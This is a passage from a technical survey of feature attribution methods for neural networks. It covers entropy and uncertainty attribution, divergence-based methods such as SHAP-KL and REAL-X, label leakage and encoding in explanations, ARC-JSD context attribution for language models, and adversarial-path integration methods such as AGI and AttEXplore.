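While the predicted class stays the same, this is the gradient of that class's probability multiplied by a negative number. The entropy map therefore differs from a predicted-class map only in its sign and in how it weights the points on the path. Perez and colleagues compared different ways of explaining entropy but did not test the predicted class's probability along the same path, so the experiments support their choice of baseline and path more than their choice to explain entropy.

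### Temperature Scope

Another way to explain a language model's entropy is to take its gradient at the input, which doesn't require a path. Liu and colleagues' Temperature Scope replaces entropy with a simpler quantity, the length of the final hidden state.

In the notation used for Fisher Scope, the logits are $z = Wy$. Separating the length of the hidden state $y$ from its direction $\hat y$ gives

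$$z = \beta \hat z, \qquad \beta = \|y\|, \qquad \hat z = W\hat y.$$

The probability of token $i$ is then proportional to $e^{\beta \hat z_i}$. In physics, $\beta$ would be an inverse temperature. A small value makes the probabilities nearly equal, and a large one concentrates them on the highest logit. If $\hat z$ stays fixed, differentiating the entropy gives

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\, \mathrm{Var}_p(\hat z),$$

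where the variance is that of the entries of $\hat z$ when we draw tokens from the prediction. The variance is positive unless all the logits are equal, so a longer hidden state means lower entropy. The gradient of $\beta$ with respect to $y$ is $\hat y$, which is why Temperature Scope scores tokens with the Fisher Scope formula but puts $\hat y$ in place of $u_1$.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these scores rank tokens in the same order as the gradient of the entropy, because the factor $-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\hat z)$ is the same for every token. This holds only if $\hat z$ is fixed, but changing a token usually changes the hidden state's direction as well as its length. The full gradient of the entropy has a second term for the change in direction, which Temperature Scope omits.

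That term can reverse the ranking. Treating the three logits of the example as the hidden state gives $y = (3, 3, 1)$ and Temperature Scope scores of (1.376, 1.376, 1.606). Feature 3 ranks first, but the gradient of the entropy is (−0.119, −0.119, 0), so feature 3 has no first-order effect on the entropy. Raising feature 3 lengthens the hidden state, which contributes −0.087 to the gradient. It also makes the entries of $\hat z$ more equal, which contributes +0.087 and cancels the first effect.

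The scores are also unsigned, so they don't show whether a token made the model more or less sure. Liu and colleagues take the hidden state after the model's last normalisation layer. In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they tested, that layer scales the hidden state to a fixed length and then multiplies each unit by its own learned factor. The resulting length varies only because these factors differ, so $\beta$ partly reflects which units are active.

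For numerical predictions, Liu and colleagues give a second interpretation. When a model continues a series of two-digit numbers, its probabilities often form a bell curve. If $\hat z$ falls off from its peak as $-b(v - \mu)^2$, where $v$ is the number and $\mu$ is the most likely one, the variance is $1/(2\beta b)$. If $b$ is constant, explaining $\beta$ also explains the variance. But the input can also change $b$, which describes the shape of $\hat z$.

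Liu and colleagues gave a Llama model part of a series from the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of the weather. Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the numbers just before the cut-off, as if the model were copying a matching pattern. For a random walk, it mostly highlighted recent numbers. On one Lorenz series, Fisher Scope gave the early numbers weaker scores than Temperature Scope did. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because Fisher Scope covers the whole vocabulary, including words unrelated to the forecast. They consider Temperature Scope the most suitable of their methods for such data, but they judged the maps by eye. Their text benchmark tracked the correct word's log-probability, not the entropy.

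### Other methods and how they compare

Some regression models output an estimate of their own uncertainty, which integrated gradients can explain like any other output. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) does this for a network that corrects gyroscope readings. The gyroscope's y-axis had the highest attribution scores for both the predicted correction and its uncertainty, while the star tracker contributed almost nothing to either. Attributing the uncertainty may therefore add little to attributing the prediction.

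Other methods define uncertainty differently. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, use Shapley-type scores to explain the width of a conformal prediction interval, a range built to contain the true value with a chosen probability. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) scores each feature by how badly a model reconstructs it. An unusual feature can therefore score highly even if it hardly affects the prediction. A second version of the method discounts the reconstruction errors using attribution scores for the prediction. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) extends entropy attribution to models with several related outputs, where a feature can affect both the uncertainty of each output and the dependence between outputs.

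The broadest direct test of gradient methods on classifiers is in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). Wang and colleagues object that the method of Perez and colleagues needs a generative model and a separate search for every image. Their alternative, UA-Backprop, splits the uncertainty into one share per class, passes the shares back to the logits, and distributes each logit's share over the pixels. It takes a single backward pass, and the pixel scores add up to the total uncertainty.

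The scores are complete because each step divides up a fixed total, but they are always positive, so UA-Backprop cannot show that a feature made the model more certain. It can also attribute uncertainty to a feature that has no effect. In the three-class example, feature 3 gets at least 24 percent of the total if UA-Backprop distributes the shares by a softmax of the absolute gradient times the input, with a temperature of 1.

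Wang and colleagues tested UA-Backprop on epistemic uncertainty by blurring the highest-scoring 2 or 5 percent of pixels in four image datasets. On average, UA-Backprop removed up to 60.7 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 58.1 percent for Blur IG, which integrates from a blurred image to a sharp one, 55.9 percent for integrated gradients and 39.4 percent for CLUE. On photographs of house numbers, UA-Backprop removed less than integrated gradients at both levels of blurring, although Wang and colleagues write that it consistently beats integrated gradients. Blur IG removed more than either on that dataset. In the tests by Perez and colleagues, Blur IG never removed more than about 10 percent of the entropy. How the generative path ranks against UA-Backprop is unknown, because Wang and colleagues did not test the generative path and the two studies used different models, blur settings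 and types of uncertainty.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough recent comparison in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, with eight measures of quality. They used a method by Bley and colleagues (2025) that runs many random variants of a network, makes an attribution map for each variant's prediction, and scores each feature by the variance of its attributions. For classifiers, they explain the variance of the predicted class's probability, so this form of the method is a predicted-class method.

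The variances don't add up to the prediction's uncertainty, because they leave out how features vary together. Suppose one variant gives two features scores of 0.3 and −0.3, and another gives them −0.3 and 0.3. The scores sum to zero in both variants, but each feature gets a positive uncertainty score.

Schiller and colleagues compared five attribution methods on a wine-quality dataset with 11 features. They ran each method repeatedly on the same input and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. With network variants made by randomly switching off neurons, the correlation was 0.967 for integrated gradients, 0.128 for LIME and 0.005 for a sampling version of SHAP. LIME and SHAP both rely on random samples, so this approach counts their sampling noise as model uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues expected both to fail and included them to check the measures. When a feature took an extreme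 value, its uncertainty rank usually rose with integrated gradients but fell with LIME and SHAP.

The deletion test separated the methods much less clearly, with scores of 1.119 for integrated gradients, 1.209 for LIME and 1.219 for SHAP, where lower is better. On handwritten digits, the deletion scores of different methods for the same images were almost uncorrelated (0.036 on average). Schiller and colleagues point out that replacing a feature can make an input unlike the training data and so create new uncertainty. This is a more serious problem when explaining uncertainty than when explaining class scores, because success in the test is measured by a fall in uncertainty.

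## Removing features and comparing predicted distributions

We can also measure a feature's effect on the predicted distribution without derivatives, by removing the feature, running the model again and computing the KL divergence between the original prediction and the new one. In the three-class example, setting feature 1 to zero changes the prediction from (0.468, 0.468, 0.063) to (0.107, 0.787, 0.107), which gives a divergence of 0.418. Removing feature 2 gives the same value by symmetry, and removing feature 3 gives 0.

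Removing each feature in turn and comparing the predicted distributions takes one run per feature and doesn't require access to the model's internals. Unlike the Fisher approximation, this method is exact even for large changes. But removing one feature at a time can miss redundant evidence. If either of two features is enough for the prediction, removing just one leaves the distribution unchanged, so both score zero.

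### Explanations as subsets of features

Jethani and colleagues give the most complete argument for scoring features by their effect on the whole predicted distribution. They treat an explanation as a subset of the input, such as the top-scoring 10 percent of features, and ask what someone who saw only that subset would predict.

Class-dependent maps, in their terms, can change with the chosen class, and class-independent maps cannot. Two popular removal methods, LIME and SHAP, are class-dependent, as are integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. A distribution-aware method is a class-independent method based on a divergence

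$$D\big(F(y \mid x)\,\|\, r(y \mid h(x))\big),$$

where $F(y \mid x)$ is the true distribution of the label $y$ given the input, $h$ perturbs the input, for instance by removing features, and $r$ is a prediction from what remains. The method must favour explanations that keep this divergence small.

Unlike Fisher scores, these distribution-aware methods can rank features differently from a class map even when there are only two classes. They give higher scores to features that keep the class's probability unchanged, whereas a class-dependent method gives higher scores to features that raise it.

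### Three lemmas about leakage

Jethani and colleagues use "label leakage" to mean that the true label looks more likely, on average over the data, given the top features than given the whole input. Formally, the average of $\log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}})$ exceeds the average of $\log F(y \mid x)$.

Their first lemma is that a class-dependent map made for the true label can leak that label. In their example, $x_1$ is random between 0 and 1, $x_2$ is always 1/2, and the label is 1 with probability $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The method shows $x_1$ when $x_1$ supports the true label and shows $x_2$ otherwise. At $x_1 = 0.2$, the full input gives label 1 a probability of 0.35. If the true label is 1, the reader sees only $x_2$ and estimates the probability of label 1 as 0.5. If the true label is 0, the reader sees $x_1$ and correctly estimates the probability of label 0 as 0.65. The true label therefore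 always looks at least as likely as it should, and sometimes more likely.

The second lemma is that class-independent maps cannot leak the label in this sense. The selected features are a processed version of the input, and processing an input cannot add information about the label. The lemma also applies to predicted-class methods. But it holds only on average, so the true label can still look too likely for an individual input.

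The third lemma concerns those individual cases. A map for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is. For example, keeping only feature 1 raised A's probability from 0.468 to 0.787. That calculation set the missing features to zero, but the lemmas use the true conditional distribution, which averages over the values the missing features might have. If features 1 and 2 were independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability of A given only $x_1 = 1$ would be 0.628, which is still too high.

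The third lemma doesn't prove that distribution-aware methods avoid this problem. Jethani and colleagues prove the lemma with an example in which one class is certain when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and has a probability of one half otherwise. At the input (1, 1), a predicted-class method shows $x_1$, which makes the class look 75 percent likely. Choosing the single feature with the smallest divergence would show $x_2$ instead, which gives the correct 50 percent.

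The three-class example is less favourable. With missing features set to zero, feature 3 has the smallest divergence of any single feature, 0.213, because it leaves the classes evenly split. Features 1 and 2 each give 0.418 alone, but keeping both gives zero. No ranking can therefore be best for every number of features kept, a limitation that Jethani and colleagues acknowledge. A ranking that puts the best pair first must start with feature 1 or 2, and a reader who sees only that feature will overestimate A or B.

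The argument also assumes that the reader sees only the selected features. This fits a clinician who reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes, but is less apt for a heatmap drawn over a photograph, because the rest of the photograph remains visible.

### SHAP-KL

To compare predictions from different subsets of features, we need a model that can handle incomplete inputs. Jethani and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, on inputs with randomly chosen features masked. They minimise the KL divergence from the label's distribution given the full input to the surrogate's prediction given the masked input. A perfectly trained surrogate would output the true distribution of the label given the visible features. Using a surrogate reduces the artefacts that arise when a model receives altered inputs unlike its training data. On complete inputs, the surrogates were about as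 accurate as the original models.

SHAP-KL then assigns each subset $s$ a value, which is higher when the subset's prediction is closer to the full one:

$$v_x(s) = -\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_s)\big).$$

The score of feature $i$ is its Shapley value, here the average increase in $v_x$ over all orders of adding the features.

In the three-class example, with zeros for missing features, the empty subset has a value of −0.213. Adding feature 1 lowers the value to −0.418, a change of −0.204, because the prediction then gives A too much probability. Adding feature 1 when feature 2 is present raises the value from −0.418 to 0. Feature 3 never changes the value, so feature 1's score is the average of −0.204 and 0.418, which is 0.107. The full map is (0.107, 0.107, 0). Its sum, 0.213, is the divergence between the original prediction and the prediction with no features, so the scores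 are complete.

This map is also a weighted average of class maps. Apart from a constant, $v_x(s)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities given $s$, weighted by the original prediction, and Shapley values are linear. SHAP-KL scores are therefore

$$\phi_i = \sum_c p_c(x)\,\phi_i^{(c)},$$

where $\phi_i^{(c)}$ is the feature's Shapley value for the log-probability of class $c$. For feature 1, these values are 1.170 for A and −0.830 for each of B and C, and their weighted average is 0.107.

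This weighted average is zero for log-probability gradients at the input, but it can be nonzero for the larger changes caused by removing features. Integrated gradients can also explain the weighted sum of log-probabilities, and in this example it gives the same map as SHAP-KL. So using the divergence doesn't require removing features.

The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so SHAP-KL estimates the scores from a random sample of subsets. It looks for scores $\phi$ that minimise the average of

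$$\Big(v_x(s) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in s}\phi_i\Big)^2,$$

and requires that they sum to the total change in value. The sampling rule favours very small and very large subsets. With the right sampling weights, the exact solution to this least-squares problem is the set of Shapley values.

### FastSHAP-KL and REAL-X

SHAP-KL has to solve this problem again for every input. FastSHAP-KL instead trains an explainer network to output the scores directly, by minimising the same squared error over many training inputs. It adapts *FastSHAP* (2021), whose network outputs a separate list of scores for every class. In tests on a marketing dataset, estimators that worked on one input at a time needed 200 to 1,000 times as many model evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy. A trained network's scores won't automatically have the correct sum. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) describes how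 to correct this, either by adjusting the scores afterwards or by penalising the error in their sum during training.

Jethani and colleagues report that explaining 2,500 retinal images took 6,348 minutes with SHAP-KL, 3,903 with integrated gradients and 0.51 with FastSHAP-KL. But training FastSHAP-KL took 2,918 minutes, so it saves time only when there are many inputs to explain.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduces REAL-X, which selects features rather than dividing a total among them. Its network gives each feature a selection probability, and these probabilities serve as the attribution map. Training minimises the divergence between the prediction from all features and the surrogate's prediction from a randomly drawn selection, plus a penalty that keeps selections small.

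### Tests on clinical data

An inclusion curve is an insertion test that tracks how well the surrogate predicts the true label. Jethani and colleagues summarise it by the area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{iAUC} = \mathbb{E}_{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid x_{\text{top } n\%})\big],$$

where $n$ runs from 0 to 100 percent. Values closer to zero are better. They prove that, with a perfect surrogate and no access to the true label, the map with the best possible iAUC comes from a distribution-aware method. None of the methods they tested optimises iAUC directly, however.

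The tests covered three tasks: detecting right bundle branch block, a heart-conduction problem, from electrocardiograms (ECGs); grading diabetic eye disease from retinal images; and using hospital discharge notes to predict readmission within 30 days. The class-dependent methods explained the predicted class. SHAP-S is SHAP with a surrogate.

| Method | ECGs | Retinal images | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
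| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | not tested |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

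The first three methods in the table, which are distribution-aware, did better on average than the others on ECGs and retinal images and slightly worse on discharge notes. All three clearly beat integrated gradients on ECGs, but only FastSHAP-KL clearly beat it on retinal images. On discharge notes, SHAP-KL beat integrated gradients by a small margin and FastSHAP-KL roughly tied with it. REAL-X failed to train on the notes with any of the five settings tried.

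The closest comparison is between SHAP-KL and SHAP-S, which differ only in whether they value a subset by its divergence or by the class's probability. SHAP-KL was clearly better on ECGs, but the confidence intervals overlap on the other two datasets. Its lead was much larger on CIFAR-10, at −1.008 against −1.461. FastSHAP-KL also beat FastSHAP on ECGs and retinal images. So replacing the class score with a divergence helped in several settings, but not all.

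Integrated gradients may have been at a disadvantage because it explained the original model, while iAUC was computed with the surrogate. SHAP-KL, FastSHAP-KL and REAL-X all used a surrogate to produce their maps.

The retinal results are also hard to interpret because Jethani and colleagues used a test set with equal numbers of all five disease grades, although 73.5 percent of the full dataset was normal. Giving every grade equal probability would score −1.609 on that test set, and five of the ten methods did worse. A surrogate that had learned the original proportions would tend to give the rarer grades too little probability, whatever features it received. The proof about the best possible map assumes no such mismatch.

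In a separate test, the class-dependent methods explained the true label. On all three datasets, many of them selected subsets of the input that made the true label look more likely than the full input did, as the first lemma allows. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL generally did not, but FastSHAP-KL slightly exceeded the full-input result on retinal images, as did SHAP-KL on discharge notes. Jethani and colleagues attribute this excess to errors in the surrogate, since the second lemma rules out leakage for these two methods. They attribute the larger excess of the class-dependent methods mainly to leakage.

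Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, treat the retinal experiment more cautiously, citing it as a case where errors in the surrogate made small subsets score higher than the full input. Ranganath worked on both papers. The lemmas don't depend on this experiment, but the surrogate errors make it weaker evidence of how much leakage happens in practice.

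### When the question is about one class

A user may want to know which features support a particular class. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. A chemist designing such a molecule needs to know which parts of it raise the predicted probability that it stops growth. A divergence cannot show this, and SHAP-KL gives features 1 and 2 of the three-class example the same score.

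Jethani and colleagues accept class-dependent methods when the user asks about the same class for every input, but they object to showing a single class's map as an explanation of the whole prediction. A reader would need the maps for all the other classes to correct for what that map leaves out, and comparing them may be too much work. They did not test this on readers, and they leave the effect on people's decisions to future work.

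The class scores behind SHAP-KL show which class a feature supports, and their weighted average shows how much the feature helps to reproduce the prediction. For feature 1, the class scores are 1.170, −0.830 and −0.830. A user could start with the map of weighted averages and look up the class scores only for the most important features.

### Selections that encode the prediction

A method can reveal its prediction through its choice of features, even without access to the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* found this in methods such as L2X and INVASE, which train one network to select features and another to predict from them. On handwritten digits, the two networks can learn a code in which the position of a single background pixel stands for the digit. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) cites an accuracy of 96 percent from one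 pixel. REAL-X prevents the networks from learning such a code by training its surrogate on random masks. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that L2X and INVASE can also leak information when one feature determines which of the others matter.

Puli and colleagues say that an explanation encodes if knowing which features the method selected helps predict the label beyond what those features' values reveal. They tested REAL-X on images made of four patches, two coloured and two showing animals. The colour determined which animal picture set the label. When REAL-X could show only one patch, it always chose the picture that set the label, so a reader would not see the colour that made that picture relevant.

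The surrogate can reward encoding. It gave encoding explanations an average log-likelihood of −0.41, compared with −0.61 for always showing the same patch. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible surrogate score never encodes, but a limit on the number of features can make that score unattainable. Their measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information in the selection itself, which lowers the encoding explanation's score to −0.87. They chose the penalty's weight by hand, and STRIPE-X also relies on trained models that can be wrong.

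*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a similar weakness for text. It built explanations from the predicted label and statistics on which words are associated with which label, without further queries to the model. As these explanations got longer, the surrogate's accuracy rose to 92.5 percent, the same as the original model's. Since iAUC relies on the same kind of surrogate, a good iAUC does not rule out encoding.

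Oosterhuis and colleagues set a stricter standard. They prove that a selection leaks nothing about the label or the hidden features only if its probability depends solely on the values of the selected features. They tested existing methods on a problem with ten binary features, for which they could calculate the lowest error possible without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had lower error than this, so all of them leaked.

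Sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR) reveals features step by step and bases each choice only on what it has already revealed. The first choice therefore can't depend on the input. If the features can take any combination of values and SUWR may reveal only one feature, its selection can't depend on the input at all.

By this standard, most attribution maps leak, including those from SHAP-KL. In the three-class example, SHAP-KL ranks feature 1 first at (1, 0, 1) but second at (1, 2, 1), so feature 1's rank reveals something about feature 2. This is hardly a fault in a heatmap over a complete input, because users want the ranking to reflect the whole input. Leakage matters when the selected features are meant to be interpreted without the rest of the input.

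Written explanations can have the same problem. Puli and colleagues gave short reviews to the language model Llama 3, each with one adjective describing the reviewer's day and another describing a film. A final remark either left the adjectives as they were or meant that they should be swapped. The researchers asked the model to list every word it had used to judge the film. For over 70 percent of the reviews, it gave the correct adjective but left out the remark that determined which adjective applied to the film.

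### Removing sentences from a language model's context

When a language model answers a question from retrieved documents, the user may want to know which sentence the answer came from. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, remove one sentence at a time and measure how the distribution over the next token changes at each position in the answer. Their method, ARC-JSD, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two distributions with their average:

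$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p + q).$$

The model first writes its answer $r_1, \dots, r_R$ with the full context $C$. Keeping that answer fixed, the score of sentence $i$ is

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{R} \mathrm{JSD}\big(P_j(\cdot \mid C),\; P_j(\cdot \mid C \setminus c_i)\big),$$

where $P_j$ is the predicted distribution at position $j$ and $C \setminus c_i$ is the context without sentence $i$. No one has to choose a target token, but the score still depends on the particular answer that the model wrote.

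JSD doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions. In the three-class example, removing feature 1 gives a JSD of 0.085 in either order, whereas the KL divergence is 0.418 in one order and 0.306 in the other. JSD also cannot exceed $\log 2$ at any position, although the sum over positions can. *IHDec* (2026), which measures the influence of each role in a conversation by removing all of that role's text, gives the same two reasons for using JSD and adds that KL divergence becomes infinite if the new prediction rules out a token that the original allowed. A softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, so in practice the KL divergence can become very large but not infinite.

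Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on three question-answering datasets with four models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They checked whether the top-ranked sentence was labeled as evidence in the dataset. On average, ARC-JSD was about 10.7 percent more accurate than the methods it was compared with, which included ContextCite. ContextCite removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the probability of the answer. For the answer "A mosquito has two wings", ARC-JSD found the sentence that mentions a pair of wings, and "two" was the token whose distribution changed most.

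ARC-JSD needs a separate run for every sentence in the context, so ContextCite with 32 runs needs less compute for long contexts, such as those in the MuSiQue dataset, which average 94 sentences. However, ContextCite was less accurate than ARC-JSD on MuSiQue.

This comparison doesn't show whether the divergence itself caused the difference in results, because ContextCite also removes sentences differently and fits a linear model. AttriBoT would be a closer comparison, but Li and colleagues don't include it in their main comparison. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), AttriBoT also removes one part of the context at a time, but it records the drop in the log-probability of the fixed answer. It gives a negative score to a sentence that is evidence against the answer, whereas ARC-JSD gives positive scores to sentences both for and against it.

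The datasets' labels also mark which sentence contains the answer, not whether the model used it. A model may have learned the answer during training. Li and colleagues suggest that when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, the software should report that the model used no passage. Scores can also be small because two sentences give the same answer, so the model can still use one when the other is removed. Removing both would distinguish these cases, but testing every pair in a 94-sentence context would take 4,371 extra runs.

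## Integration paths built from the model's own gradients

Removing a feature changes the input in a single step, while integrated gradients changes it gradually, along a straight line from a baseline that the user picks. Several newer methods use the model's gradients to determine the path instead. Most of them start at the input, follow the gradients until the prediction changes, and integrate along the way. These methods don't need a hand-picked baseline, but they still require a target.

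### The path and the output

Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be a path that starts at $x'$ when $\alpha = 0$ and reaches the input $x$ when $\alpha = 1$, and let $F$ be any function that returns a single number. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

On each small stretch of the path, the formula multiplies the slope of $F$ with respect to a feature by the distance the feature moves. On a straight line, $d\gamma_i/d\alpha$ is always $x_i - x'_i$, which gives the formula for integrated gradients. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, explain that the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ on any path, by the fundamental theorem for line integrals. This requires the derivatives to exist almost everywhere on the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic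 Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which is not differentiable where the two features are equal. They are equal everywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients is undefined for that path.

The user has to choose both $\gamma$ and $F$, and the two choices are independent. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define an attribution method, including the reference point and the path. They leave out the output because they fix it beforehand as a class logit.

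In the three-class example, the logits are linear, so every path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) gives the same logit map. The probabilities are not linear, so their maps depend on the path. For the probability of A, the straight line gives (0.482, −0.348, 0), moving feature 1 fully before feature 2 gives (0.454, −0.319, 0), and the opposite order gives (0.362, −0.227, 0). All three maps sum to 0.135. The path changes how this total is divided among the features, but the map still explains class A unless $F$ changes.

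### Adversarial Gradient Integration

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, replace the baseline with adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the model assigns to a different class. Their method, AGI, explains a class $t$ as follows:

1. Pick $k$ of the other classes at random.
2. For each picked class $i$, start at the input and compute the gradient of that class's probability. Move every feature by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the probability.
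3. At each step, also compute the gradient of the probability of $t$, multiply it by the movement of each feature, and subtract the result from the map.
4. Stop when $i$ becomes the model's top class, or after a maximum number of steps.
5. Add up the $k$ maps.

Each class $i$ therefore contributes

$$\phi_j^{(i)} = -\sum_{\text{steps}} \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_j}\; \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

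to the score of feature $j$. The minus sign is there because the algorithm travels away from the input, while the scores describe the journey back to it.

The sampled classes determine where each path goes and ends, while class $t$ supplies the quantity that AGI integrates. AGI needs this target class even though the published algorithm lists only a classifier, an image, a step size, a number of classes and a maximum number of steps as inputs. Step 3 uses $t$ directly, and step 1 needs it to define the "other" classes. Pan and colleagues call $t$ the true class. When the true label is unknown, the model's top class has to stand in for it, which makes AGI a predicted-class method.

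The method sums over rival classes because the gradient for $t$ equals minus the sum of the gradients for all the other classes, by the cancellation described earlier. Pan and colleagues infer that explaining why the model chose $t$ amounts to explaining why it rejected each rival. The equality holds at a single point, but they assume, without proof, that something similar holds for whole paths that end at different points.

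The input (1, 0, 1) from the three-class example shows what the sum contains. For this input, the model gives A a probability of 0.787 and B and C 0.107 each. With very small steps, the path towards B lowers feature 1 and raises feature 2 until they are equal at (0.5, 0.5, 1). The path towards C lowers features 1 and 2 and ends at (0, −1, 1).

| Path, explaining the probability of A | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
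|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from (0, 0, 0) | 0.454 | 0 | 0 | 0.454 |
| AGI path towards B | 0.224 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.365 |
| AGI path towards C | 0.436 | −0.118 | 0 | 0.319 |
| AGI total | 0.660 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.683 |

Integrated gradients must give feature 2 a score of zero because its value equals the baseline, as with black pixels and a black baseline. AGI gives feature 2 positive credit on the path towards B, since its low value is partly why the model prefers A to B. But this credit nearly disappears in the total because the path towards C pushes feature 2 below zero. That path moves both features equally far, although feature 2 has much less effect on C, because the algorithm keeps only the signs of the gradient. Pan and colleagues use the signs to help the attack get past local maxima.

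The total is also hard to interpret as a share of any quantity. Each path's map sums to the fall in A's probability on that path, so the total grows with the number of classes sampled. Dividing by $k$ would fix this, because the scores would then sum to A's probability at the input minus its average at the $k$ adversarial examples. This is the version of completeness that Lundstrom and colleagues define for methods with many baselines.

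At the tied input (1, 1, 1), the AGI map depends on the choice of $t$. If A is the class to explain, the path towards B ends almost immediately, and the path towards C gives (0.482, −0.348, 0), the same map as integrated gradients. If B is the class to explain, the scores of features 1 and 2 swap, even though AGI doesn't require the user to choose a baseline.

Pan and colleagues also argue that their path is better than a straight line because it corresponds to the shortest route in the network's last hidden layer. The output layer is usually linear, so steepest ascent in the last hidden layer's space follows a straight line. But AGI takes its steps in the input space. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the hidden layer with respect to the input and $w$ is the direction that raises a class's score, a small step along the input gradient moves the hidden layer along $JJ^\top w$, which generally points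 away from $w$, so the hidden path is curved as well. Using only the signs of the gradient bends it further. The argument therefore motivates the path but doesn't guarantee that it is the shortest in the hidden layer.

On ImageNet, AGI samples 20 of the 999 other classes. Pan and colleagues justify this by arguing that what separates a Labrador from a cat also separates a shepherd dog from a cat. Similar classes may well be interchangeable in this way, but the explanation would be incomplete if the sample missed a close alternative to the predicted class.

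### Boundaries, attacks and counterfactuals

Boundary-based IG follows a straight line, as IG does, but starts at the nearest point where the model's top class changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, describe it as an analysis of gradients near decision boundaries. It explains the predicted class, and the other classes matter only because they determine where the boundary lies. For the input (1, 0, 1), the nearest such point is (0.5, 0.5, 1), so the line coincides with AGI's path towards B and gives the same scores. The input (1, 1, 1) already lies on the boundary, so the path has no length and every feature scores zero.

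Zhu and colleagues themselves work on AttEXplore, a method that integrates along the path of an adversarial attack. In the basic attack they describe, each step is

$$x^{(n+1)} = \Pi\big[x^{(n)} + a\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x^{(n)}; y)\big)\big],$$

where $L$ is the loss for the label $y$, $a$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls the image back if it strays too far from the original. The map explains the model's decision for $y$, which for an image classifier is the predicted class. Unlike AGI, this attack has no destination. It makes $y$ less likely and lets any rival rise. In the three-class example, an attack on A always lowers feature 1 and raises feature 2, so it heads for B and never explores what separates A from C.

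AttEXplore looks for adversarial examples that transfer, meaning that they also fool other models. Zhu and colleagues tried ten attacks designed for this purpose and call the best-performing version AttEXplore++. Transferable attacks are useful when an attacker can't see inside the model, but their value for explanation is less obvious, because a change that fools many models may reflect the data they share more than the model being explained.

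Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, give the path a destination by way of an example. The user supplies a reference image $x^r$ from a different class, and the method alters the input step by step so that its hidden representation $h$, normally the second-to-last layer, approaches that of the reference. The final altered image becomes the baseline. The score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\;\frac{\partial \|h(x^{(j)}) - h(x^r)\|^2}{\partial x_i}\;\frac{\eta}{W_j},$$

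where $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th image on the path, $\eta$ is the step size and $W_j$ normalises the gradient. The first factor is the gradient of the score for the input's own class. The second is the direction of travel.

IG² therefore involves two classes, one through $f$ and another through the reference. In the three-class example, if the logits serve as the hidden layer and the reference is (0, 1, 1), where B is the top class, the path runs straight from (1, 0, 1) to the reference, and the map for A's probability is (0.399, 0.281, 0). A reference from class C would give a different path. Zhuo and Ge write that, to their knowledge, no earlier path method used counterfactual gradients. AGI multiplied the gradients of two classes in the same way three years earlier, although its path follows a rival class's probability. IG² adds the comparison with a real example in a hidden layer.

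### Local Path Integration

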